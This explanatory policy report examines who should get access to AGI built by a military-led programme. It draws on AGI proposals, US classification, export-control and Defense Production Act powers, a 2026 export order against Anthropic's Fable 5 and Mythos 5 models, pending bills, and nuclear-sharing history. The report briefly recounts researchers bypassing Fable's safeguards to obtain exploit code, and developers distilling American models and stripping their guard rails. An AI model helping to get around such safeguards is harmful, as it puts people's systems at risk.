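# Military or public release of AGI: who should have access

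## What a military-led AGI programme would have to decide

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Private companies lead the effort to build it, but since 2024 a congressional commission, several researchers and at least one head of a leading AI company have raised the idea of a government project instead, often modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. If the armed forces led such a project and it worked, someone would have to decide who may use the result: the government alone, allied governments, selected companies, or everyone.

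No government has announced a military-led AGI programme, so predictions about how one would handle access must draw on written proposals, older technologies with both civilian and military uses, and how the US government treats the private models of 2026.

### What counts as a military-led programme

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. The *2024 Report to Congress* of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then adds that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could meet the first standard and fall far short of the second. The lower standard is better suited to a question about access, because the decision arises as soon as a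 model can do most people's work, which may be well before it outperforms the best of them at everything.

A military-led programme is an AGI project that a defence ministry or armed service directs and funds, regardless of who employs the engineers. Direction matters most here because the body that decides what to train will usually also decide who gets access.

By that test, a private laboratory with a large military customer does not qualify. The Pentagon is already such a customer. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital official, Cameron Stanley, said up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial frontier models. Before the platform existed, perhaps 80,000 people in the department used AI. But the companies still own the models. A software developer asked Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's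 head of national security partnerships, whether the company's contracts would compel it to hand the Pentagon an AGI. She answered "No" and added, "We control which models we deploy." SoylentNews, a site that summarizes press reports, carried the exchange in March 2026.

A nationalised AI laboratory need not belong to the military. A state could buy or seize it and put it under a civilian department. People also want public ownership for very different reasons. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls for expropriating the AI companies partly because he sees them embedding themselves in the security state, so a Pentagon programme would presumably appal him. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) treats part-ownership mainly as a question of how to distribute the wealth that AI creates. A government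 with a minority stake might collect dividends without choosing what the company trains.

Public-private partnerships are harder to classify, because the label covers any arrangement in which government and companies share money, staff or buildings under contract. A partnership is military-led if the defence department sets the goals and pays for the work, even when companies employ all the engineers, but not if the companies set the goals and the department rents the product. The law can also change whether a project is military-led without changing who owns it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct scarce supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. A government that used the Act to take most of the advanced computing hardware could, in effect, ban frontier training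 anywhere else, though she adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this without Congress or the courts. The Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in early 2026, and Fortune speculated, in a report collected by SoylentNews, that doing so would have been "a sort of soft nationalization".

A military can have a very large AI budget without running an AGI programme. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked Congress to raise funding for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million in fiscal year 2026 to $55 billion in 2027. The group's job is to develop and field large numbers of drones and other uncrewed systems, for which the question of public access does not arise.

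### What there is to release

A military-led AGI programme would hold at least four kinds of thing that behave differently once they leave the programme, although people often talk about releasing or withholding "the AGI" as if it were one object.

| Kind of release | What the recipient can do with it | Whether the programme can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Run the model on any sufficiently powerful computers, study it, retrain it, strip out its safeguards | No |
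| Hosted access (use of a model that stays on its owner's computers) | Send requests and receive answers, within whatever limits the owner sets | Yes, at any time, and the owner can log or refuse each request |
| Outputs (a drug design, a software fix) | Use that one result without ever touching the model | No, though only that result has left |
| Research knowledge (training methods, experimental results) | Build something similar, given enough computers and data | No |

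Suppose the programme's model designs a drug against a new strain of influenza, and four groups each receive something different. The weights stay on military computers, where the defence ministry and a few other federal agencies run them. An allied government's disease laboratory gets hosted access, with every request logged, so that its scientists can check the design against samples from their own patients. Several pharmaceutical companies get research knowledge, in this case the method used to train the model to predict how molecules behave in the body, and use it to build a narrower tool of their own. The public gets the drug, which may save the lives of people who have never had access to the model.

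That example is an easy case. Software fixes are harder to handle because publishing one also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can exploit it on every machine whose owner hasn't yet installed the fix. A programme that found thousands of such flaws would have to consider the order in which to tell people.

The kinds of access also overlap, because a rival with enough answers from a hosted model can train a cheaper imitation, a practice known as distillation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that Chinese developers were copying American models this way for a fraction of the price and then removing the guard rails, according to The Cipher Brief. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American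 models. Both are official American accounts of a competitor, and it is hard to measure how much of that progress comes from copying. If they are even roughly right, giving very many users hosted access gives away some of the value of the weights, and a programme could not treat that access as entirely reversible.

### Who could receive it

Four groups of users cover most of the choices, though none of them is as uniform as its name suggests.

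The programme would first have to decide which federal agencies get access. The armed service that runs it, the intelligence agencies, a civilian health department and the staff of a congressional committee have different uses for an AGI and different claims to it. During the Manhattan Project, even the vice-president did not know what the government was building, a precedent that the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks the United States should avoid. Access also starts before any formal decision about it, because the programme's own staff are the first users. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a model used only internally already carries risks, since outsiders may steal its weights and its developers may misuse it.

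Allied governments are the second group. Some could contribute something to the project, such as researchers or a place in the chip supply chain, and could bargain for more than hosted access. Others would have nothing to offer in exchange. Governments that are neither allies nor declared enemies have no obvious place in the scheme and would get the same access as the public unless they negotiated something better.

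Companies selected for access might include the contractors that built the model, banks and power grid operators that need it to defend themselves, and manufacturers that can turn its designs into goods. The US government began selecting companies this way in 2026 for private models with advanced cyberattack capabilities. Whoever chooses the companies gives them an advantage over competitors without access.

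The last group is the public, which a general release can reach through hosted access or open weights. These two options differ more than most of the others because a hosted service can turn away a customer, whereas anyone can download open weights, including the armed forces of rival states.

### What the proposals say about access

The USCC has made the nearest thing to an official call for such a programme. All twelve commissioners voted for its 2024 report, and the first of the report's ten key recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would give the executive branch funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and authority to sign multiyear contracts with them. The secretary of defence would give goods in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the top grade in the government's priority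 system for defence orders, which requires suppliers to fill those orders ahead of other customers'.

Both measures concern building AGI, and the commissioners did not say who would use it. "Acquiring" a capability implies that somebody ends up holding it, presumably the United States government, but contracts with cloud companies could just as well leave the model in a company's data centre with the government as its first customer. The commissioners did not clearly propose a military programme either, since the rating is the only task they gave the defence secretary. According to a news report quoted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* (2024), the Commission stressed public-private partnerships and offered no specific investment strategies. The recommendation implies only one consequence for access, which comes from the rating. If chips go to the programme first,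 other AI developers wait longer for theirs, and the public could feel the effects years before AGI exists.

The Commission's later reports provide little of this detail. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* (2025) reports that in 2025 the Commission put a high-priority recommendation about the race in advanced technologies, including AI, in a classified annex. The public therefore cannot evaluate it. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarizes the Commission's November 2026 advice on AI and chips as covering security reviews of Chinese models and conditions on chip exports.

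Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 Situational Awareness, that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He calls the forecast descriptive, and thinks officials will not leave superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human) to a start-up once they believe it is close. He argues mainly that private laboratories cannot keep Chinese intelligence from stealing their model weights, and that no chief executive should personally command what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction. He does not expect soldiers to run the laboratories. The project "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization", and the defence department might deal with the AI companies much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. That would still be a military-led programme under the definition above if the department directed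 the work.

He also sketches what amounts to an access policy. Military uses stay with the government permanently. Close allies, among which he names Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries, join a pact to pool resources, modelled on the secret wartime agreement between Churchill and Roosevelt on nuclear weapons. A wider group of states, including non-democracies, receives the peaceful benefits in return for giving up superintelligence projects of its own. Companies can pursue civilian applications "once the initial peril has passed, and the world has stabilized". The public gets what the companies then sell and, according to a footnote, open-weight models that lag "a couple years behind". He rejects open release of the best models because he thinks it would hand them to the Chinese government and every terrorist group.

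This answers the question for all four groups, but it omits the step the rest depends on. Aschenbrenner does not say who would declare the peril over, or by what test, and a government that benefits from an emergency is a poor judge of when it ends. His precedents also make his case look stronger than it is. He points out that nuclear weapons stayed with the state while private firms built power stations, and that Boeing built bombers for the air force before it used the technology in the 707 airliner. In both cases the civilian product was a separate object from the weapon. With a general model, the same weights may be able to design both a vaccine and a pathogen. Separating civilian from military use would therefore require limits on what each user may ask, or a deliberately weaker model, and his examples contain no equivalent of either.

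The lag of a couple of years looks doubtful too. Michael told the senators that the American lead over China was six to twelve months. If he was right, an American model that reached the public two years late would be behind Chinese models that people could already download.

Other writers have focused on how to run a government project safely. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether the United States should have one, proposes seven safety features, including a board with legal power to block the training of new models or the expansion of a system's permissions. None of the seven governs which outsiders may use the model. She does urge the project's leaders to plan for the world after AGI from the first day, and access would belong in that plan. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively argues against merging the West's efforts, because a single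 project would concentrate too much power. The number of projects also matters a great deal for access. While several developers are near the frontier, a programme that refuses someone access withholds only one of several models. Once it has absorbed the other developers, its policy determines who can use any frontier model.

### The starting point in December 2026

Private companies build the leading models, and the US government has so far chosen to bargain with them. In September 2026 AI executives signed an accord on frontier-model safety with President Trump, who had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On that occasion, the vice-president praised working with the companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026,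 *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Stanley, the Pentagon official, said his department wants to harness the American companies' commercial dominance.

None of this refutes Aschenbrenner's prediction, because its deadline has not arrived and he expected the companies to join "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). An accord could be the first step towards a merged project or a substitute for one. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but also that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory".

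The larger difference from the 1940s is that more than a billion people already use AI, many of them with models close to the best in existence. The public had no earlier version of the atomic bomb when the army built it in secret. A restrictive programme would be withholding its best model from people who expect a better one every few months and would have some idea of what they were missing.

If the programme grew out of the existing companies, it would also inherit their customers. It could keep improving the current services up to some limit, freeze them at the level they had reached, or withdraw them. Withdrawal would be the hardest to defend, and the programme would lose goodwill and subscription revenue, which now pays for part of the computing that it would otherwise have to ask Congress to fund. Improvement up to a limit seems the most likely choice, and it would be the least noticeable,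 since customers would lose nothing they already had.

Some users would not stay under the programme's ceiling, because an ordinary company that found it too low could download a Chinese open-weight model. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already use these models widely, often in ways that are hard to track. They do so because the models are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier in performance, and because no American open-weight model competes at that price and quality, according to the committee. The US government cannot monitor these models from the outside or switch them off. Even the USCC's proposed reviews, in Radio Free Asia's summary, would apply only to designated uses such as critical infrastructure, national security work and sensitive personal data.

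## The legal powers that decide who may use a model

No American statute gives the government a general power to decide who may use an AI model. Officials who want to restrict a model's use must rely on a power that Congress or a president created for another purpose, such as guarding state secrets or managing supplies in wartime. Five such powers apply, and nearly all of them work better on a model the government trained than on one a company trained with its own money.

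| Power | Effect on a model from a government programme | Effect on a model that a company trains at its own expense |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Can keep the weights secret from the first day of training | None, unless somebody adds classified information to the model |
| Patent secrecy order | Little, since the model is secret already | None, unless the company applies for a patent |
| Export control | Covers whatever the programme leaves unclassified | Can cover the weights; lawyers dispute whether it covers hosted access |
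| Defense Production Act | Helps the programme get chips and contractors | Can put the government at the front of the queue |
| Contract terms | The government sets most of them | The company can refuse them |

### Classification

Classification would be the simplest power for a military-led programme to use. Executive Order 13526, signed by President Obama in 2009, sets the rules for marking information confidential, secret or top secret. An authorised official may classify information on certain subjects, including weapons and intelligence, if the official can describe the damage that its release would do to national security. The government must also own or control the information, or have had it produced. A military-led programme meets that condition even if a contractor does all the training in its own data centre, because the contractor is producing the model for the government.

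Someone has to decide to make information secret, except for nuclear weapons information, which the law calls Restricted Data and treats as secret from its creation. But a programme can get much the same effect by writing a classification guide before training starts. The guide sets a classification level for each kind of material the programme expects to produce, such as weights, training code and test results. Staff mark every new file to match, so the weights are secret as soon as they are saved.

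Anyone who wants to use the model then needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning that their work requires access. With rare exceptions, only American citizens can hold clearances, so the programme would lose most foreign researchers even without export controls.

A model's outputs are harder to classify than its weights. In the earlier example of the influenza drug, the programme could not give the design to a manufacturer until somebody had decided that it was unclassified. Officials could manage that for one drug, but they could not review every answer from a model that handles millions of questions a day. The programme would have to write rules that sort answers by subject, or else treat all of them as secret. Those rules might affect outsiders more than the decision about the weights does.

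Classification applies only to the government's own information. If a private laboratory independently works out the same training method, the programme cannot classify the laboratory's version. The order also forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or restrain competition, and it exempts basic scientific research with no clear connection to national security. Some of an AGI programme's findings would probably qualify for that exemption, but the officials who decided this would be the ones who wanted to keep the findings secret.

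The government normally can't classify a company's model. When the Pentagon runs a commercial model on a secret network, the documents that staff feed into it are secret, but the model itself remains on sale to everyone. If the Pentagon retrained its copy on those documents, it would have to classify the new weights, since a model can sometimes reproduce its training data, but the original would stay on sale.

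### Secrecy orders on patents

Outside nuclear matters, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 comes closest to letting the government classify a private person's idea. When an inventor applies for a patent, the patent office shows the application to the defence agencies if it might bear on national security. If the head of an agency concludes that publication would do harm, the commissioner for patents orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent, even if the inventor has never taken public money. She can appeal to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation, but if she publishes anyway she can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. In peacetime an order lasts a year at most, but the agency can keep renewing it.

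The Act applies only when someone files a patent application, so a company can avoid it by not filing. AI companies tend to keep their training methods as trade secrets, and they don't have to describe a model's weights to the patent office to sell access to the model. A secrecy order could hide a new chip design or training technique from competitors, but it couldn't stop customers from using a finished model.

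### Export control

Companies need a US government licence before they pass certain goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the licensing system for dual-use technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The State Department runs a stricter system for weapons and related technical data, and a model built for combat might fall under the State Department's system instead.

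Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that shows controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. For example, if an Indian engineer on a work visa opens controlled source code in San Francisco, her employer has exported it to India. The rule exempts US citizens and permanent residents, but a company may need a licence to share the technology with most of its other staff.

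The bureau can impose a control in two ways. It can add a technology to a public list, which usually takes months and a round of public comment. The Biden administration did this for the weights of advanced models in its AI Diffusion Rule, but the bureau under President Trump rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The bureau can also send one company a confidential "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company at once. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

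Export control rules exempt software that is already in wide public circulation, so they can do little about open weights once people have downloaded them. They also don't apply to dealings between Americans, so an American company may, at least in principle, sell a controlled model to any citizen in the United States. Since the government issues the licences, export control would not stop a military programme from sharing its own model with an ally.

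### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950, a law about supply, would let the president require a company with a frontier model to serve the government first. That would not in itself stop anyone else from using the model, though service for private customers would suffer if government work filled the company's data centres.

Controlling how a product reaches the civilian market is harder. The president must first find that the product is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without causing real hardship in that market. It is odd to call a model scarce, because another copy costs almost nothing. The chips that run it are scarce, so a president could more easily ration those.

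The Act also probably cannot force a company to make something new. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority defence orders, a supplier may reject an order for an item it does not supply. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Act in early 2026, the company could have argued that a Claude without its usual safeguards was an item it did not supply. The Pentagon eventually chose a different sanction.

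The Act also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used that power in 2023 to make developers report their safety tests, and Trump rescinded the requirement on his first day back in office (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them every few years.

### Contract terms

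A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and what the government can do under one depends largely on who paid for the development. Under the Pentagon's standard clauses, the government gets unlimited rights in software whose development it funded in full, so it may copy the software, change it or give it to anyone. It gets much narrower rights in software developed with private money, and for ordinary commercial products it generally accepts the same licence as other customers. A military-led programme could therefore use and share its model almost as it chose, while a department that rents a commercial model has only the rights the company agreed to.

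The Pentagon wrote its contract clauses before large AI models existed, and they don't clearly settle who controls the weights when a military version is built at public expense on top of a company's own model. A programme that grew out of the existing companies would probably begin with this kind of model.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how far contract power goes when the two sides disagree. The company wanted extra limits on military use of its models. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that talks broke down, and that in March 2026 the defence department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and began to look for other suppliers. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic sued, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers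 during cybersecurity review*. Rozenshtein calls the supply-chain designation "legally dubious". Unable to command its supplier, the government cut off its own access and left the public's in place, roughly the reverse of what people fear from a military programme.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that it was too good at finding software flaws to distribute widely. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which asks several departments to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the defence department, then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers see the assessments only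 "as appropriate".

This already gives one part of the defence department a say over models that it neither owns nor trains. The rest of the scheme is voluntary for developers. A developer may ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose trusted partners to receive the model early.

The order's 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", the first outside organisations to receive it. Press reports, including one in the Los Angeles Times, usually describe it instead as a period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does, so a company could comply fully and still keep the public waiting for a year.

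The 30 days were a compromise. A May draft allowed up to 90, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also includes less-noticed measures to widen access. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

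Section 3(c) bars reading section 3 as authority for any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. The order therefore creates no licensing power, but section 5 leaves agencies the authority they already had under other laws, and the Commerce Department used some of that authority ten days later. Section 5 also bars anyone from suing to enforce the order, so a developer that thinks the NSA director has misjudged its model has no claim under the order.

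### The June 12 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. That Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using either version, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic wrote that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

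Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone. The export control therefore cut off every American user, even though export controls do not legally apply to sales between Americans.

This was the first known use of export control against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm warned that customers had obligations too. For example, a bank might unknowingly make a deemed export if its internal software automatically sent requests to Fable and a foreign employee could use that software.

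The letter became public on June 16. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country. It also cited a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Harvard Law Review essay raises a more basic objection that using a hosted model may not be an export at all.

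The deemed-export rule covers the "release" of technology or source code. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, since it doesn't reveal the technology, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review finds it "a considerable stretch" to call that exchange a release. Commerce could reply that a user might extract the technology through distillation. But the rules exempt compiled software from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it, so the bureau has not previously treated the mere possibility of extraction as enough for a release.

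Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter was public, thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He separates three things that Commerce might be trying to control:

- The weights are the cleanest fit, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on them would affect only the company's foreign staff, who might include the people best able to fix the problem.
- An individual answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary for building cyberattack tools. That would justify blocking some answers, and a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters didn't work.
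- Remote use as such is the most doubtful. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export control to it, a step that Rozenshtein thinks members took because existing law didn't traditionally apply.

The law is clearer about model weights than about hosted access, even though AI companies guard their weights anyway and nearly everyone uses the best models through hosted access.

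Sanctions law may not have served the government better. The president can use it to block a wider range of transactions, and the Treasury has already applied it to some cloud services for Russia, but Congress excluded "informational materials" from that power. When the company Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23, it argued that this exclusion protects Fable. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left the court with much less to decide.

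A military programme would not need to make these arguments. Its model would be classified before anyone outside had used it, so there would be no customers to cut off and nobody with an obvious reason to sue.

#### The evidence and the way back

The government acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. By his account, which Rozenshtein relays, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export control as a last resort when the company refused.

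Anthropic tested the claim by giving the same tasks to other models. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried could write the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a stake in the result. But Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond what other public models already posed. Anthropic has the better case on the public evidence, and the government has not published any evidence that would change that.

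The government eased the restrictions in two stages. On June 26 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", a phrase that also appears in the executive order. His letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, therefore returned for a small group before Fable 5, the version built for the public. This sequence makes more sense if the government was judging the users rather than the models.

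On June 30 Commerce withdrew the controls, and Fable returned the next day after a 19-day absence. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government expanded early access to future models, quick warning of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for official testing. Some of this continued existing work, and the executive order describes such cooperation as voluntary, but Anthropic made the promises just after losing its best product to an export order.

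### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6, on the day of the partial relief for Mythos. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said it was starting with a few trusted partners at the government's request and had told the government who was taking part. Reporters wrote that the government had approved the customers, of whom there were roughly 20. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but had not foreseen that the government would approve each customer.

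OpenAI assessed that the model did not cross its threshold for critical cyber risk. The company went along with the request because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks, but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". GPT-5.6 went on general release on July 9, as the company had hoped.

Both episodes took place before the framework that the executive order called for was ready. An official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was finished (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, among the companies it was meant for, still hadn't seen the details on the morning of an August 4 briefing, according to people familiar with the plans (Semafor, *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). That evening, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model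 evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News, and on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). By then outsiders still didn't know which models it covered, or whether a company in the scheme could share a model with a foreign government.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. If the NSA published its benchmark, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities the agency considers dangerous. But a government can keep its tests secret and still publish the threshold that triggers them. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that encryption export rules worked this way for decades, with the key lengths that required a licence made public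 and the methods of assessment classified. She accepts that security review before release is reasonable, but wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the resulting model.

The public has also lost a source of information. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models has stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A classified military programme would be at least this secretive from the start, and no company could publish its side of a dispute as Anthropic did in June.

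### Licensing in practice, or a voluntary arrangement

Critics argue that the US government now licenses frontier models without admitting it. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, calls the regime "informal" and complains that it has no consistent rules. Their argument doesn't depend on any company being legally required to comply. Two weeks after seeing its rival lose two models in an afternoon, OpenAI accepted a request to limit its launch. De Mooy thinks that laboratories have probably calculated that resisting would harm them more than complying.

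The government replies that nobody has to take part. The order says so explicitly, the framework is officially voluntary, and OpenAI described its limited launch as voluntary. On this view, Anthropic's case was an exception: officials used an ordinary export power against a specific flaw after the company had declined to deal with it. De Mooy, although a critic, agrees on the law, writing that the government has no statutory power to make companies hand over models for review unless it invokes the Defense Production Act.

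The reply describes the order correctly but is unconvincing about what happens in practice. By Sacks's own account, the government made a request, the company refused, and the government then used compulsion. Anthropic had not skipped any review and had worked with the government on testing Fable for weeks before the launch, so the episode doesn't show what would happen to a developer that ignored the framework altogether. But a company deciding whether to refuse a request only needs to know that it could lose a product by refusing, and companies have known that since June.

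The arrangement also lacks most of the safeguards of ordinary licensing. A drug company seeking approval knows what it must prove and can challenge a refusal. De Mooy notes that nobody has defined when the review period starts, what justifies extending it, or what happens when it expires. She also notes that about 100 organisations had access to restricted models by August, without any published criteria for choosing them. This leaves room for favouritism. Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order against Anthropic, which he had already expelled from the Pentagon. None of this proves that the order was a punishment, but without published standards, neither Anthropic nor the government could show whether it was.

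AI companies have made further voluntary commitments linked to the accord their executives signed in September. On December 3, officials met six signatories, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The milestones announced that day cover monitoring and internal controls, not who may use a model.

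### The bills in Congress

Anthropic, the company that lost most from this improvised power, wants Congress to create a proper one. Its June 12 statement supported letting the government block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". As of December 4, 2026, three serious proposals would go some way towards that, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

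Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the oldest of the three bills, in the House on July 23. It would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, report safety incidents and submit to independent review (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The July version would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte had not endorsed her changes by the end of November. Hashim and colleagues judge the new version the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

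Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to ordinary licensing because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the Act would change less than it appears to, and developers might prefer a statute to the existing framework, which they can't read.

The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Frontier developers released several new models in the autumn of 2026 alone, so they could release many more before those measures begin.

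Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, though in a friendlier Congress. The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. A bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and in September he dismissed the industry's own calls for regulation.

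All three proposals address private developers, and a Commerce Department official would probably not forbid the Pentagon to use a model it had trained itself. The same gap appears in a much stricter bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September. As WLRN describes it, the bill would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. Unless the final text also covers the government, a military-led programme would be the only lawful way to build superintelligence in the United States.

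## How nuclear technology was shared, 1943 to 1974

The United States has once before had a military programme with a near-monopoly on a powerful new technology. The army ran the Manhattan Project, and American officials then spent three decades deciding who else could have what it had produced. They released different things to different groups, roughly in this order:

| Recipients | What they could get | From |
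|---|---|---|
| American hospitals and laboratories | Radioactive isotopes | August 1946 |
| Foreign hospitals and laboratories | Isotopes, with priority for medicine and biology | Autumn 1947 |
| Britain and Canada | Information in nine agreed areas | 1948 |
| American companies | Reactors of their own, under licence | 1954 |
| Friendly governments | Research reactors, fuel and training | Mid-1950s |
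| Britain | Weapon designs | 1958 |
| American companies | Reactor fuel of their own | 1964 |

### From the army to a civilian commission

At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) compares its plant and payroll with those of the whole American car industry. Companies such as DuPont did much of the work under contract, but the army gave the orders, so this report counts the project as military-led. Vice-President Harry Truman succeeded Roosevelt in April 1945 and got his first full briefing on April 25, less than three months before the first test explosion.

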